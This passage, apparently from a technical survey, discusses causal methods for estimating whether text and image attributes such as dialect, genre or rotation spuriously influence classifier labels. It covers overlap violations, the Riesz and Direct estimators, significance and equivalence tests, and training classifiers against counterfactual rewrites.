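Another approach looks for real examples that are nearly alike. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, estimate the effect of single words this way. For each sentence s that contains the word w, they take up to five words on either side of w and turn this context into a vector with BERT, a pretrained language model. They then search for the most similar context around a different word, in a sentence s* without w. With labels of 1 and −1, the effect is the average difference over the N sentences that contain w:

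τ = (1/N) × Σ (y_s − y_s*)

In film reviews, the phrase "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence, and its match, "it's rare to see a movie that", comes from a negative one, so this pair contributes 2 for "refreshing". "Smoothly under the direction of spielberg" and its match, "it works under the direction of kevin", both come from positive sentences, so the pair contributes 0 for "spielberg". If most pairs for "spielberg" contribute 0, the word is correlated with positive reviews but doesn't make them positive.

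People can read the matched pairs, which is an advantage over a network's average. But the method only works well if the data contain good pairs. Wang and Culotta's film reviews supplied 8,882 matched sentences for 366 words, about 24 per word, and some of the closest matches were not close. As a result, plainly genuine and plainly spurious words could get very similar values of τ. So they trained a second classifier on τ, measures of match quality and some related quantities, using 200 to 300 words that people had marked as spurious or genuine. It ranked a random spurious word above a random genuine one between 66% and 82% of the time, depending on the dataset. This is useful, but it requires some of the hand labelling that an effect estimate was meant to replace.

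### When the input reveals the attribute

All of these estimators need overlap: at every value of X, both values of A must be possible. In *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) study the stricter version that most guarantees require, in which p(X) always lies between some η above 0 and 1 − η. They show that under this condition no classifier can predict A from X with an accuracy above 1 − η. A classifier's accuracy can therefore be used to test for overlap. If a program recognises the dialect of a tweet from its text 99% of the time, η is at most 0.01.

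Adjusting for more variables makes missing a confounder less likely, but it also makes A easier to predict. D'Amour and colleagues prove that a given η limits how much information all the variables together can provide about A, however many there are. With a hundred variables, each can add on average at most a hundredth of that limit. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) raises the more philosophical problem that if an example could never have had the other value of A, it is hard to say what its outcome would have been with that value.

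In the extreme case, X is a whole text, which reveals its dialect, so p(X) is 0 or 1 for every tweet. Likewise, an image shows whether it has been rotated. RieszNet's loss then has no minimum. For an AAE text, the combination (X, 0) never occurs in the data, so the squared term doesn't constrain α(X, 0), and the loss can always fall further as α(X, 0) becomes more negative. The α that training produces depends on how smooth the network is and when training stops.

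Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, argue that adjusting for the whole text is unnecessary. Consider the effect of politeness on how soon an email gets a reply. The adjustment can leave out wording that only conveys politeness, but it must keep anything that may affect both the tone and the reply, such as the topic. Their method reduces each text to two numbers, the predicted outcome if the email is polite and the predicted outcome if it is rude. Many different emails, some polite and some rude, have nearly the same pair of numbers, so overlap is possible again. They estimate the propensity score from this pair, then use the score and the two predictions in the double machine learning formula. The predictions come from separate heads because a single model could infer the tone from the text and ignore the politeness label A.

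Gui and Veitch tested their estimator on 10,685 Amazon music reviews, with the star rating as the attribute, the product type as the confounder, and simulated outcomes for which the true effect was either 0 or 1. The cases with an effect of 0 are the relevant ones for spurious attributes. Across four settings of noise and confounding, an estimator that used only the outcome model had an average bias between 0.08 and 0.50, while theirs had a bias between 0.002 and 0.11, although the simpler estimator was slightly better in the easiest setting. The estimators differed more in their confidence intervals. The simpler estimator's 95% intervals excluded the true value of zero in at least 98% of the runs, so relying on them would have meant declaring almost every spurious attribute causal. Gui and Veitch's intervals excluded zero in 19% to 43% of the runs, which is much better but still far above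 the 5% expected of 95% intervals.

Among real complaints to a consumer finance regulator, polite ones were 3.8 percentage points less likely than others to get a response within 15 days. After adjustment, the estimated effect of politeness was a 20-point increase in that chance, with an interval from 17 to 23. Nobody knows the true effect, but the change of sign shows how much the estimate can depend on the adjustment.

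Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) study the same problem for larger language models in *The Confounder Trap*. They prove that if the best possible classifier predicts A from a representation of the text with error rate R, then at most a share R/α of the texts can have a propensity score between α and 1 − α (here α is a margin, not the Riesz representer). With an error rate of 1% and a margin of 0.1, at most 10% of the texts are usable for comparison. A richer representation captures more confounding but also lowers R, which lowers this bound.

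To fix this, they remove the words that define the attribute before building the representation. For example, removing "loved" and "hated" from "I loved this book!" and "I hated this movie!" eliminates the difference in sentiment but keeps the difference in product, which may be a confounder. They prove that this preserves overlap if the remaining words carry no information about the attribute beyond what the confounders explain. They warn against erasing everything in the representation that predicts the attribute, because that would also erase the confounders, which predict it by definition.

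Masking suits Syn-Text, where genre is a short list of words, and perhaps comments that mention a religion. It is harder to apply to dialect, which affects spelling and grammar as well as vocabulary. The gap left by a masked word can also reveal the attribute, for example if only the texts with A = 1 had such a word to remove. Neubrander and colleagues report that masking improved overlap and reduced bias in their simulations, compared with representations of the full text.

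In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) instead treat the whole text as the cause and search for the feature with the largest effect. They give every text a score for a feature, such as the share of raters who would call it formal, and keep each score away from 0 and 1. "Turning on" formality then means giving more weight to texts with high scores, so no text has to be purely formal or informal, and overlap holds by construction.

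This is a serious problem for finding spurious attributes. In Syn-Text, light genres and praise tend to occur together, so giving more weight to light genres also gives more weight to praise. Genre would then appear to have an effect unless praise was among the background variables that the method holds fixed. The method is better suited to Wibisono and Wang's own example, in which an instructor wants to know how to word a course description so that more students enrol. They let the user exclude the text's content and search only its style, which limits the problem but does not separate one feature of style from another.

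### When the input lies between the attribute and the label

A second difficulty would remain even with perfect overlap. When annotators see only the text, the attribute gives no further information about Y once the text is known, so the difference between E(Y | X, A = 1) and E(Y | X, A = 0) is zero. This holds for complaining, which is a causal attribute, as well as for dialect. Adjusting for the whole text blocks the path we want to measure, just as adjusting for complaints hid the effect of the broken part.

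Together, the two difficulties mean that the data may not determine a single estimate, even one of zero. Suppose a complaint raises the probability of a negative label by 0.8. One network could detect the complaint in the text and ignore the recorded attribute, while another does the reverse. Both would make the same predictions for every real example, but Direct would estimate an effect of 0 with the first and 0.8 with the second, even though the complaint's true effect is the same. A penalty on large weights, which Kumar and colleagues tried at various strengths on the images, tweets and comments, could favour relying equally on the complaint in the text and the recorded attribute, which would give an estimate of 0.4.

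The formula for labels made from the input alone avoids this problem by changing the text along with the attribute. Kumar and colleagues are not quite clear about whether they did this. Their formula for Riesz leaves X unchanged, but they also write that the estimator assumes access to counterfactual examples. For that reason, they expected it to beat Direct on tweets and comments, and were surprised that Direct did about as well.

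Counterfactual texts introduce their own errors because a rewrite seldom changes just one thing. Kumar and colleagues made the counterfactual comments by deleting any words that appeared on a list. The list for race includes "black" and "white" but also "obama", "clinton" and "trump", so the deletion also removes some of a comment's political content. If political comments are rated toxic more often, the estimated effect of race would include part of that difference.

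Language models allow finer control. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, generate texts with a language model and vary one feature at a time using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal state into separate features. They still find that naive estimates are significantly biased, because a text contains both the feature under study and everything else one might adjust for. They correct this by residualising the covariates, which in general means subtracting the part of them that another variable predicts. In non-randomised data, subtracting everything related to the attribute would be open to Neubrander and colleagues' objection that this discards confounders. That is less of a risk in a controlled experiment, because the experimenter decides which texts get the feature. Wibisono and Wang also describe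 related work by Imai and Nakamura, who have a generative model produce or reproduce the texts and then use its internal representation for the adjustment.

### Estimates for attributes that should have no effect

Kumar and colleagues tried Direct and Riesz on several attributes that have no effect or that they presume have none. Besides Syn-Text and MNIST34, they used 10,000 of the tweets (Twitter-AAE) and three subsets of Civil-Comments, in which a comment counts as toxic if its toxicity score is above 0.5. The subsets for race (black or white) and gender (male or female) have 5,000 comments each, and the subset for religion (Muslim or Christian) has 4,000.

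The table lists the Direct estimate first and the Riesz estimate second. The Syn-Text figures are for the version that records praise and blame.

| Dataset and attribute | κ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-Text, genre | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.03 | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.08 / 0.03 | 0.16 / 0.05 | 0.22 / 0.15 |
| MNIST34, rotation | 0.02 / −0.01 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.27 / 0.31 |
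| Twitter-AAE, dialect | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.31 / 0.37 |
| Civil-Comments, race | 0.02 / 0.06 | 0.04 / 0.09 | 0.05 / 0.09 | 0.08 / 0.11 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.22 / 0.27 |
| Civil-Comments, gender | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.09 / 0.12 | 0.12 / 0.18 |
| Civil-Comments, religion | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.08 / 0.08 |

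Both estimators remove most of the association. At κ = 0.99, the unadjusted difference in the label between the two values of the attribute is 0.98 if both labels are equally common (0.68 for Syn-Text), while the largest estimate in the last column is 0.37. But that is still larger than the 0.29 effect of fruit or flower, which is a real cause of the label in Syn-Text. The estimates are least reliable when the association is strongest, which is when a classifier is most likely to rely on the attribute.

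The errors seem to have more than one source. For MNIST34, they stay at or below 0.06 up to κ = 0.8 and then rise steeply, as one would expect from a shortage of examples that break the pattern. The Syn-Text errors with Riesz look similar. Such a shortage would not explain the Twitter-AAE estimates, which climb steadily from the start and are always about a third of 2κ − 1, the size of the plain association (0.07 out of 0.2 at κ = 0.6, 0.12 out of 0.4 at 0.7, and 0.27 out of 0.8 at 0.9).

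The way Kumar and colleagues set κ may explain it. For the tweets and the comments, they kept the majority group at a fixed size and drew fewer examples from the minority group. Suppose some tweets are ambiguous, meaning that their words don't reveal the mood, and that half of these are happy and half sad in either dialect. To reach κ = 0.8, they would keep all the happy AAE tweets and only a quarter of the sad ones, so 80% of the remaining ambiguous AAE tweets would be happy, compared with 20% for SAE. Dialect would then predict the label even among tweets that are alike in every other way, and adjusting for their words could not remove this. If about a third of the tweets were ambiguous and the words determined the mood of the rest, the estimates would be about a third of the association even with unlimited data.

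(Kumar and colleagues do not make this calculation, and other explanations are possible. But the low accuracy of mood classifiers on these tweets does suggest that many are ambiguous. In MNIST34 the digit and colour settle every label, so this source of error is absent.)

This way of setting κ also changes the amount of data. For every 1,000 tweets in the majority group, there are 1,000 in the minority group at κ = 0.5, 250 at 0.8, 111 at 0.9 and only 10 at 0.99, so the total falls by almost half. Kumar and colleagues caution against comparing results across values of κ on these datasets. A worse estimate at a higher κ may come from the stronger association, the smaller sample or both.

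In the Civil-Comments subsets at κ = 0.99, the Riesz estimate is 0.27 for race, 0.18 for gender and 0.08 for religion. Since κ is the same for all three, the estimates must depend on more than the strength of the association. At κ = 0.5, where the association is gone, the estimates for race are only 0.02 and 0.06, so the 0.27 does not show that race has a real effect on the ratings.

Small differences in the table are unreliable because each figure is the mean of three runs and has no error bar. The estimates also depend heavily on the rule for choosing among trained networks. The table uses the networks with the lowest validation loss. With the most accurate ones instead, the Riesz estimate for MNIST34 at κ = 0.99 rises from 0.31 to 0.50, and the one for Syn-Text at κ = 0.9 rises from 0.05 to 0.20. Kumar and colleagues recommend Riesz with the loss rule, but at κ = 0.99 it is closer to zero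 than Direct only on Syn-Text. Direct is as close or closer on the other five, so the more elaborate network shows little benefit without its correction.

### Errors in the labels and attributes

So far, every label and attribute value was correct. If a random share ρ of the labels is wrong, every effect is multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. An effect of zero stays at zero, but with 20% of the labels wrong, the effect of fruit or flower shrinks from 0.29 to 0.17, the same value that Riesz gives for dialect at κ = 0.8. Random errors in a balanced attribute shrink its own effect in the same way. These errors therefore make causal attributes look more like spurious ones.

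Errors that depend on the other variable are worse, because they can make an effect appear where there is none. If half of the tweets in each dialect were happy, and the rule that detects the emoji missed 10% of the happy AAE tweets and none of the happy SAE tweets, dialect would have an apparent effect of −0.05.

Errors can also occur in measuring the attribute. Suppose a dialect program labeled a fifth of the happy SAE tweets as AAE, perhaps because of their exclamations, and made no other mistakes. Of 1,000 tweets with 250 of each kind, it would label 550 as AAE, of which 300 are happy, and 450 as SAE, of which 200 are happy. The share of happy tweets would then be 55% for AAE and 44% for SAE, a gap of about 0.1 when the true gap is zero. A program that infers the attribute from the same words that express the mood can easily make mistakes like this. Gui and Veitch rule out such mistakes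 by assuming in their proofs that a reader always perceives the attribute the writer intended.

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduces *design-based supervised learning*, which combines a language model's labels for every document with expert labels for some of them. If experts check a random sample, the average difference between their labels and the model's estimates the model's average error, and adding this difference to the model's average corrects it. For example, if the model labels 45% of all AAE tweets happy, and the experts' share in the random sample is 5 percentage points higher than the model's, the corrected share is 50%. The correction works like the one in double machine learning, with the advantage that the researcher chose the probability of checking each document and does not have to estimate it.

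In tests on 18 classification tasks from social science, the method had little bias, and its confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. However, it depends on the experts being right, and it is designed for labels used as the outcome of a regression, with all the documents available from the start. It would therefore help when a program labels an outcome such as mood or toxicity. But in the search for spurious attributes, the program often labels the attribute itself, such as dialect, and *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* explicitly leaves aside the use of text as a predictor.

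## From an estimated effect to a verdict

Most remedies for spurious attributes require a yes-or-no verdict, but an effect estimate is a number such as 0.17. The simplest way to get a verdict from an estimate is to set a cut-off. If we call an attribute spurious whenever its estimated effect is below 0.1, the Riesz estimates correctly identify rotation in MNIST34 as spurious at κ = 0.8, where the estimate is 0.04, but miss it at κ = 0.9, where the estimate is 0.20. The two settings differ only in how often rotation agrees with the label. A cut-off of 0.35 would classify rotation correctly at every κ, but it would also label the fruit-or-flower attribute in Syn-Text spurious, although its true effect is 0.29.

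### Failing to find an effect

In a significance test, the cut-off depends on the amount of data. Suppose, for simplicity, that there is no confounding and about half of the labels are positive. The estimated effect is then the difference between the shares of positive labels at the two values of the attribute. With n texts at each value, its standard error is about √(0.5/n). The effect is significant at the 5% level if the 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, excludes zero.

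Here are two invented attributes of product reviews:

| | Texts at each value | Estimate | 95% interval | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 100 | 0.10 | −0.04 to 0.24 | −0.02 to 0.22 |
| Exclamation mark | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.006 to 0.034 | 0.008 to 0.032 |

The effect of complaining is not significant, but treating complaining as spurious for that reason may mean discarding an attribute with an effect of 0.24. The effect of exclamation marks is significant but so small that removing them would barely affect a classifier.

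An equivalence test presumes the opposite, that the attribute has an effect worth keeping. The analyst first chooses a margin, the largest effect they will treat as zero, say 0.05. The attribute counts as spurious only if the whole 90% interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The interval is 90% because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. Exclamation marks pass this test, so they count as spurious. Complaining does not pass, but its interval includes some values inside the margin, so the verdict is "undecided".

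With 100 texts at each value, no attribute could pass, because the interval is 0.23 wide and the margin allows at most 0.10. Even an estimate of exactly zero would need about 540 texts at each value to pass.

Neither test protects against bias. More data of the same kind would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

Testing more attributes makes false positives more likely. If 20 attributes have no effect and we test each at the 5% level, we should expect one to look causal by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each attribute is tested at the 0.25% level, and its estimate must be at least about 3 standard errors from zero to pass.

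The correction makes the test more likely to miss true effects. With 100 texts at each value, the ordinary test misses a true effect of 0.2 about a fifth of the time, and the corrected test misses it more than half of the time. If attributes without a significant effect are treated as spurious, the classifier will learn to ignore a causal attribute each time this happens. Running 20 equivalence tests also requires a correction, because each one has up to a 5% chance of declaring an attribute spurious when its effect is right at the margin.

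### Effects that average to zero

Even a perfect estimate can lead to the wrong verdict, as the colours in MNIST34 show. The label there is the exclusive or (XOR) of colour and digit:

| Colour | Digit | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If all four combinations of colour and digit are equally common, half of the labels are 1 whether we set colour to 0 or to 1. The same holds for digit, so each has an average effect of zero. But together they determine the label completely, and a classifier that ignored either one could do no better than chance.

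The average also depends on the mix of images. If 70% of the images had digit 0, the effect of colour would be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and if 30% did, it would be −0.4. The rule that produces the labels is the same in all three cases. Less extreme versions of this may be common in text. For instance, the word "sick" is praise in some reviews and a complaint in others.

Colour in the balanced data is not strictly a spurious attribute, because it has no association with the label either. A rule based only on the effect would wrongly classify it as spurious. Checking for an association first would prevent this mistake.

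One remedy is to examine the conditional effects before averaging them. Changing the colour from 0 to 1 changes the label by +1 for digit 0 and by −1 for digit 1. Both effects are nonzero, and so is the average of their squares.

Another remedy is to estimate joint effects by setting both attributes at once. The comparison should cover all four combinations, because changing colour and digit together from (0, 0) to (1, 1) leaves the label at 0. Either remedy needs much more data than estimating a single average effect. With ten binary attributes, each attribute has 512 conditional effects, one for every setting of the other nine, and many of those settings will be rare or absent in the data.

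Kumar and colleagues treat digit and colour as one combined attribute when they define κ for MNIST34. If the combined attribute is 1 for exactly the images where the two differ, it equals the label, apart from any labelling errors, and its effect is as large as possible. But one has to know beforehand which attributes to combine, and finding that out should be part of the search for spurious attributes.

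### Comparing predictions with and without the attribute

In *Asymmetry Learning for Counterfactually-Invariant Classification in OOD Tasks*, Mouli and Ribeiro (2022) start with a list of known transformations, such as rotating an image. Instead of averaging effects, their method searches for the simplest causal model that connects the label to the transformations associated with changes in it. The classifier should be invariant to the other transformations. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates the idea with a swinging pendulum, where the property to ignore is the initial potential energy.

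According to Kumar and colleagues, the method's score compares the probability of the label given the whole input with its probability given a representation that leaves out the attribute and keeps as much as possible of everything else. If the two probabilities are equal for every input, the attribute has no arrow to the label in the causal graph.

When the label is the XOR of colour and digit, knowing both makes the label certain, but knowing only the digit leaves its probability at 0.5. The two probabilities therefore differ by 0.5 for every image, so colour cannot be mistaken for a spurious attribute.

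A hidden confounder can make an attribute with no effect on the label appear to matter more than one with an effect. In Syn-Text with praise and blame unrecorded and κ = 0.8, leaving out genre, which has no effect, changes the probability of the label by 0.21, because genre carries information about the missing praise. Leaving out fruit or flower, which has an effect, changes it by only 0.145.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. The method scores every subset of the listed attributes, including the empty subset, and treats the attributes in the lowest-scoring subset as spurious.

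| Dataset | Verdict of Mouli and Ribeiro's method |
|---|---|
| Syn-Text | Correct below κ of about 0.8; above that, no spurious attribute |
| MNIST34 | No spurious attribute at any κ |
| Twitter-AAE | Correct (dialect) at every κ |

Kumar and colleagues, who propose a competing method, ran these tests outside the usual setting for Mouli and Ribeiro's method. They note that Mouli and Ribeiro did not consider transformed attributes that correlate with the label. Mouli and Ribeiro's original experiments were on two physics tasks.

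The MNIST34 result is the strangest of the three because Kumar and colleagues prove that the score should identify the spurious attribute in data like these, where all the causal attributes are recorded. The failure presumably comes from estimating the score with a network trained on finite data, and a better implementation might improve the result.

The success on the tweets also calls for some caution. Dialect was the only candidate, so the method could return only dialect or nothing. Kumar and colleagues suggest that it succeeded because the spurious correlation is weak compared with the influence of the causal features, but this is hard to reconcile with κ = 0.99. They also report that counterfactual augmentation, which the method uses after its verdict, did not make classifiers properly invariant. If the scores came from classifiers with the same defect, a classifier could score well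 for ignoring dialect without actually ignoring it.

Effect estimates do not always give better verdicts. Assuming that dialect has no effect, a cut-off of 0.1 on the Riesz estimates gives the wrong verdict for dialect from κ = 0.7 upwards, while Mouli and Ribeiro's method was right throughout. For rotation, the same cut-off gives the right verdict up to κ = 0.8, where their method found nothing.

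### Independence tests for labels that cause the features

Estimating attributes' effects on the label cannot identify the spurious ones if the label came first, as in the chest scans. Zheng and Makar (2022) designed a procedure for this situation in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*. Their example is a program that should recognise diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, in photographs of the eye. Each training photograph comes with other facts, such as the camera's quality and the patient's sex and sugar intake.

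A fact on the list can mislead the program only if it is connected to both the disease and the image. This leads to two tests for each fact:

1. Is it independent of the disease, given all the other facts on the list? If so, drop it.
2. Is it independent of the image, given the disease and all the other facts? If so, drop it.

Any attribute that remains after these tests counts as a shortcut. Camera quality remains if patients with the disease tend to visit clinics with better cameras. Sugar intake is connected to the disease, but it affects the photograph only through the disease, so the second test removes it.

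Independence tests lose power when one of the variables is a whole image. Zheng and Makar therefore train a network on half of the data to predict the listed facts from the image, and then run the second test on the network's predictions for the other half. Because they run many tests, they use a significance level of 0.001.

The procedure was tested on bird photographs with 12 binary attributes. Two were real shortcuts. The background agreed with the type of bird about 75% of the time, and a pattern of black patches imitating camera faults agreed about 65% of the time. The other ten attributes affected the label but not the image. The procedure found exactly the right two in all ten simulations. With the second test run on the raw images instead, it found both in only one simulation and one of the two in the other nine.

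This is a good result, although the simulated data satisfied the method's assumptions and the associations were moderate compared with κ = 0.9 or 0.99. Zheng and Makar drop a fact from the list of shortcuts when they find no dependence, so a test with low power misses real shortcuts, and a strict significance level such as 0.001 lowers the power further. Too little data would lead to a different mistake here, because if we read a non-significant effect as proof of spuriousness, we would discard useful attributes.

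The most important assumption is that the shortcuts and the label do not cause each other. If someone adds "small haemorrhages in the retina" to the list of facts, they will pass both tests and count as a shortcut, because they occur with the disease and are visible in the image. Yet they are what the program should look for. The cloudy patches on the chest scans would also be wrongly counted as a shortcut. The tests can pick out shortcuts only if someone has already removed the real signs of the disease from the list.

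### Doubly robust feature selection

When the label does come last, and the attributes are columns in a table, one can test each column for a direct effect on the label. Soleymani, Raj and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Feature Selection via Orthogonal Search*, do this with double machine learning, the debiased estimation described earlier. For each attribute X_j, they predict both the label and the attribute from all the other attributes. They then check whether the two sets of prediction errors go together:

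χ_j = E[ (Y − E(Y | others)) × (X_j − E(X_j | others)) ]

χ_j is zero exactly when X_j is not a direct cause of the label, under three assumptions: the direct causes affect the label linearly, the label causes none of the attributes, and nothing unrecorded influences both the label and an attribute. The attributes may affect each other in almost any way, including in cycles. "Doubly robust" refers to how the errors of the two models multiply, as in the debiased estimators.

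The method needs one test per attribute instead of a search through all subsets. In simulations by Soleymani and colleagues, it correctly classified 95% of the variables in graphs with 10 or 20 variables and 80% in graphs with 50. Lasso, a regression that sets small coefficients to zero, reached 91%, 90% and 77% in graphs with 10, 20 and 50 variables. The method's advantage is modest, and on datasets of only 100 observations Lasso had the better F1 score, which penalizes both missed causes and false ones.

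This statistic also fails on XOR. Colour and the label move together for digit 0 and in opposite directions for digit 1, so the products of the errors are +0.25 and −0.25, which average to zero.

Quinzan, Soleymani and colleagues (2023), in *DRCFS*, replaced it with one that squares the differences before averaging:

χ_j = E[ (E(Y | all attributes) − E(Y | all except X_j))² ]

For both colour and digit in XOR, this is either (1 − 0.5)² or (0 − 0.5)², and both equal 0.25. The effects no longer cancel, and the direct causes need not act linearly. Quinzan and colleagues use a paired t-test to decide whether χ_j is zero. They correct for multiple tests by limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of errors among the attributes declared causal.

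The method still assumes that the label equals some function of its direct causes plus noise independent of all the attributes, and that the label causes none of the attributes. Quinzan and colleagues show with two examples that if either condition fails, data in which an attribute causes the label can look identical to data in which it does not. The method therefore does not apply to the chest scans or to data with hidden confounders of the label.

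Binary labels do not quite fit the model either, because their noise depends on the attribute, which violates the assumptions. For example, if 90% of texts with praise and 10% of texts with blame are positive, the noise is +0.1 or −0.9 for praise and +0.9 or −0.1 for blame. The squared statistic still makes sense for such labels, but the stated guarantee does not strictly apply.

Quinzan and colleagues tested the method on four standard networks of variables with known structure:

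| Network | Other variables | Accuracy | Number misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEHRA | 23 | 0.74 | 6 |
| ALARM | 36 | 0.833 | 6 |
| ARTH150 | 106 | 0.915 | 9 |
| ANDES | 222 | 0.973 | 6 |

The last column follows from the accuracies. Quinzan and colleagues report that the method missed no direct cause in any of the four, so every error is a variable it wrongly declared causal. They describe the number of false positives as very low, which is fair for ANDES but generous for MEHRA. This error matters most to someone looking for spurious attributes, because it leaves a spurious attribute undetected.

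A high κ also makes a causal attribute's effect much harder to distinguish from zero. Suppose the attribute always changes the probability of the label by 0.8. If its two values are equally common and unrelated to the other attributes, χ_j is 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.16. If the other attributes predict it with 99% accuracy, χ_j falls to 0.8² × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.006, even though the effect is the same size.

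### Keeping the number

Kumar and colleagues object to all hard verdicts of "spurious" or "causal" because a wrong one either forces the classifier to ignore a causal attribute entirely or lets it use a spurious one without limit. AutoACER therefore passes the estimated effect itself to the training penalty.

The Riesz estimates for dialect illustrate the trade-off between a cut-off and a graded value. At κ = 0.8, the estimate is 0.17. With a cut-off of 0.2, dialect would be classed as spurious and the classifier would have to ignore it, which is right if the true effect is zero. With the graded value, the prediction should shift by 0.17, which is too much in that case. At κ = 0.9, the estimate is 0.27, so the cut-off would remove all restrictions on dialect, while the graded value would still limit its influence to 0.27.

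So the graded value does better than a verdict when the verdict would have been wrong, and worse otherwise. That trade-off seems worthwhile at high κ, where wrong verdicts are most likely and using the spurious attribute would help a classifier most. At low κ, a verdict may well be better. Neither helps with XOR, since both assign colour a zero.

The graded value is also harder to interpret. Suppose the operator of a comment filter wants to know whether dialect should influence the filter's decisions. An estimate of 0.17 could mean a small real effect or no effect plus bias, and the operator would need to respond differently to each. A verdict is at least a definite claim that people can check and dispute.

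One could train with the estimated effect and publish the result of an equivalence test beside it, reporting "undecided" when the test is inconclusive. But the test would have to allow for bias as well as chance. With thousands of tweets and an estimate of 0.17, an ordinary 90% interval, which allows only for chance, would probably lie wholly above a margin of 0.05. The published verdict would then be that dialect matters, even if the estimate were due to bias.

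## Training a classifier to match the estimated effects

AutoACER uses the estimated effects in an extra term of the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. The classifier predicts the label for each training example and for its counterfactual example, and the extra term grows as the difference between the two predictions departs from the estimated effect. If f is the predicted probability that the label is 1, the loss for one example is

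loss = task loss + R × Σ_i ( f(x with A_i = 1) − f(x with A_i = 0) − TE_i )²

The task loss is the ordinary penalty for a wrong prediction. The sum runs over the listed attributes, and R sets the weight of the second term.

Take a happy AAE tweet from the set with κ = 0.8, where the Riesz estimate for dialect is 0.17. Before training, Kumar and colleagues rounded each estimate to the nearest value on a short list. For tweets and comments the list was −1, −0.5, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1, so the target here is 0.1. The table shows the loss for three pairs of predictions, with R = 10:

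| Prediction for the tweet | Prediction for its SAE rewrite | Task loss | Squared distance from target | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |

The last row has the lowest loss because the task loss covers only the original tweet, so raising the prediction for the rewrite does not by itself increase that loss. But if the classifier treats the rewrite like a real SAE tweet, its predictions for real SAE tweets rise too, which increases the task loss because 80% of those tweets in this training set are sad. Such a classifier therefore has to rely less on dialect and more on the other words.

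The rounding partly restores the cut-off that Kumar and colleagues wanted to avoid, since any estimate between −0.05 and 0.05 becomes zero.

Their printed formula also differs from the one above in a way that could matter a lot. It always subtracts the copy's prediction from the original's, whichever of the two has A = 1. With a target of 0.3, the penalty for an AAE tweet would be zero if the AAE version scored 0.3 higher, while the penalty for an SAE tweet would be zero if the SAE version scored 0.3 higher, and no classifier can do both. If the dialects are equally common, the total penalty is smallest when the difference is zero, whatever the target. The experiment code may well handle the sign correctly. If it followed the printed formula, it trained the classifier to be invariant to dialect, and the size of the estimate hardly mattered.

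Kumar and colleagues tried R = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and kept the model with the highest overall accuracy on the validation data. They chose this rule because it does not require knowing which attribute is spurious. But if the validation data have the same skew as the training data, the rule favours a weak penalty, because a classifier that uses dialect gets more of the validation tweets right.

### Where the pairs come from

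For the two artificial datasets, the pairs are nearly ideal. The program that made an MNIST34 image can make the same image with the other rotation. For Syn-Text, Kumar and colleagues changed the genre in the underlying table and generated a new sentence, so "comedy" and "romance" might become "horror" and "crime". The names of fruits or flowers may also change, but only to others of the same kind.

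The tweets depend on GPT-3.5, whose rewrites often change more than the dialect. One SAE tweet about a meal at a restaurant came back in AAE with an exclamation mark and the hashtag "#CrackerBarrelCravings", which make it sound more enthusiastic. In another, "don't sit there" became "don't siddity there", although "siddity" means stuck-up. (GPT-3.5 also adds capitals, but these are harmless because the classifier's version of BERT converts everything to lower case.)

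Side effects like these can give a classifier a new bias. Suppose that GPT-3.5 adds an exclamation mark whenever it rewrites a tweet into AAE, and that an exclamation mark correctly raises the predicted probability of "happy" by 0.1. The target effect for dialect is zero. For SAE originals, the penalty disappears if AAE spelling lowers the prediction by 0.1, which cancels out the exclamation mark. For AAE originals, whose rewrites have no added mark, the penalty disappears if the spelling has no effect. With equal numbers of both, the best compromise is for AAE spelling to lower the prediction by 0.05. The classifier could also reduce the penalty by ignoring exclamation marks, but it would lose a useful clue.

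The comments have a different problem. Each is paired with a copy that lacks the words on a list. The list for gender includes "he", "she", "woman" and "father", so each pair compares a comment that mentions gender with one that doesn't. But the attribute whose effect Kumar and colleagues estimated distinguishes male from female. Either change could have zero effect on the outcome even if the other doesn't.

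*RATE* (2024) partly corrects for imperfect rewrites. It measures how an attribute affects the scores that a reward model gives to a language model's answers. A language model rewrites each answer to change the attribute, then rewrites the result to change it back. If the rewrites had no side effects, the twice-rewritten answers would score the same as the originals. *RATE* compares the first rewrite with the second instead of with the original, which cancels any side effect present in both. This would remove the influence of an added exclamation mark if the second rewrite kept the mark, but not if it removed the mark along with the AAE spelling. The same procedure could supply training pairs for AutoACER, but it would require twice as many rewrites.

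### Changing the labels of rewritten texts

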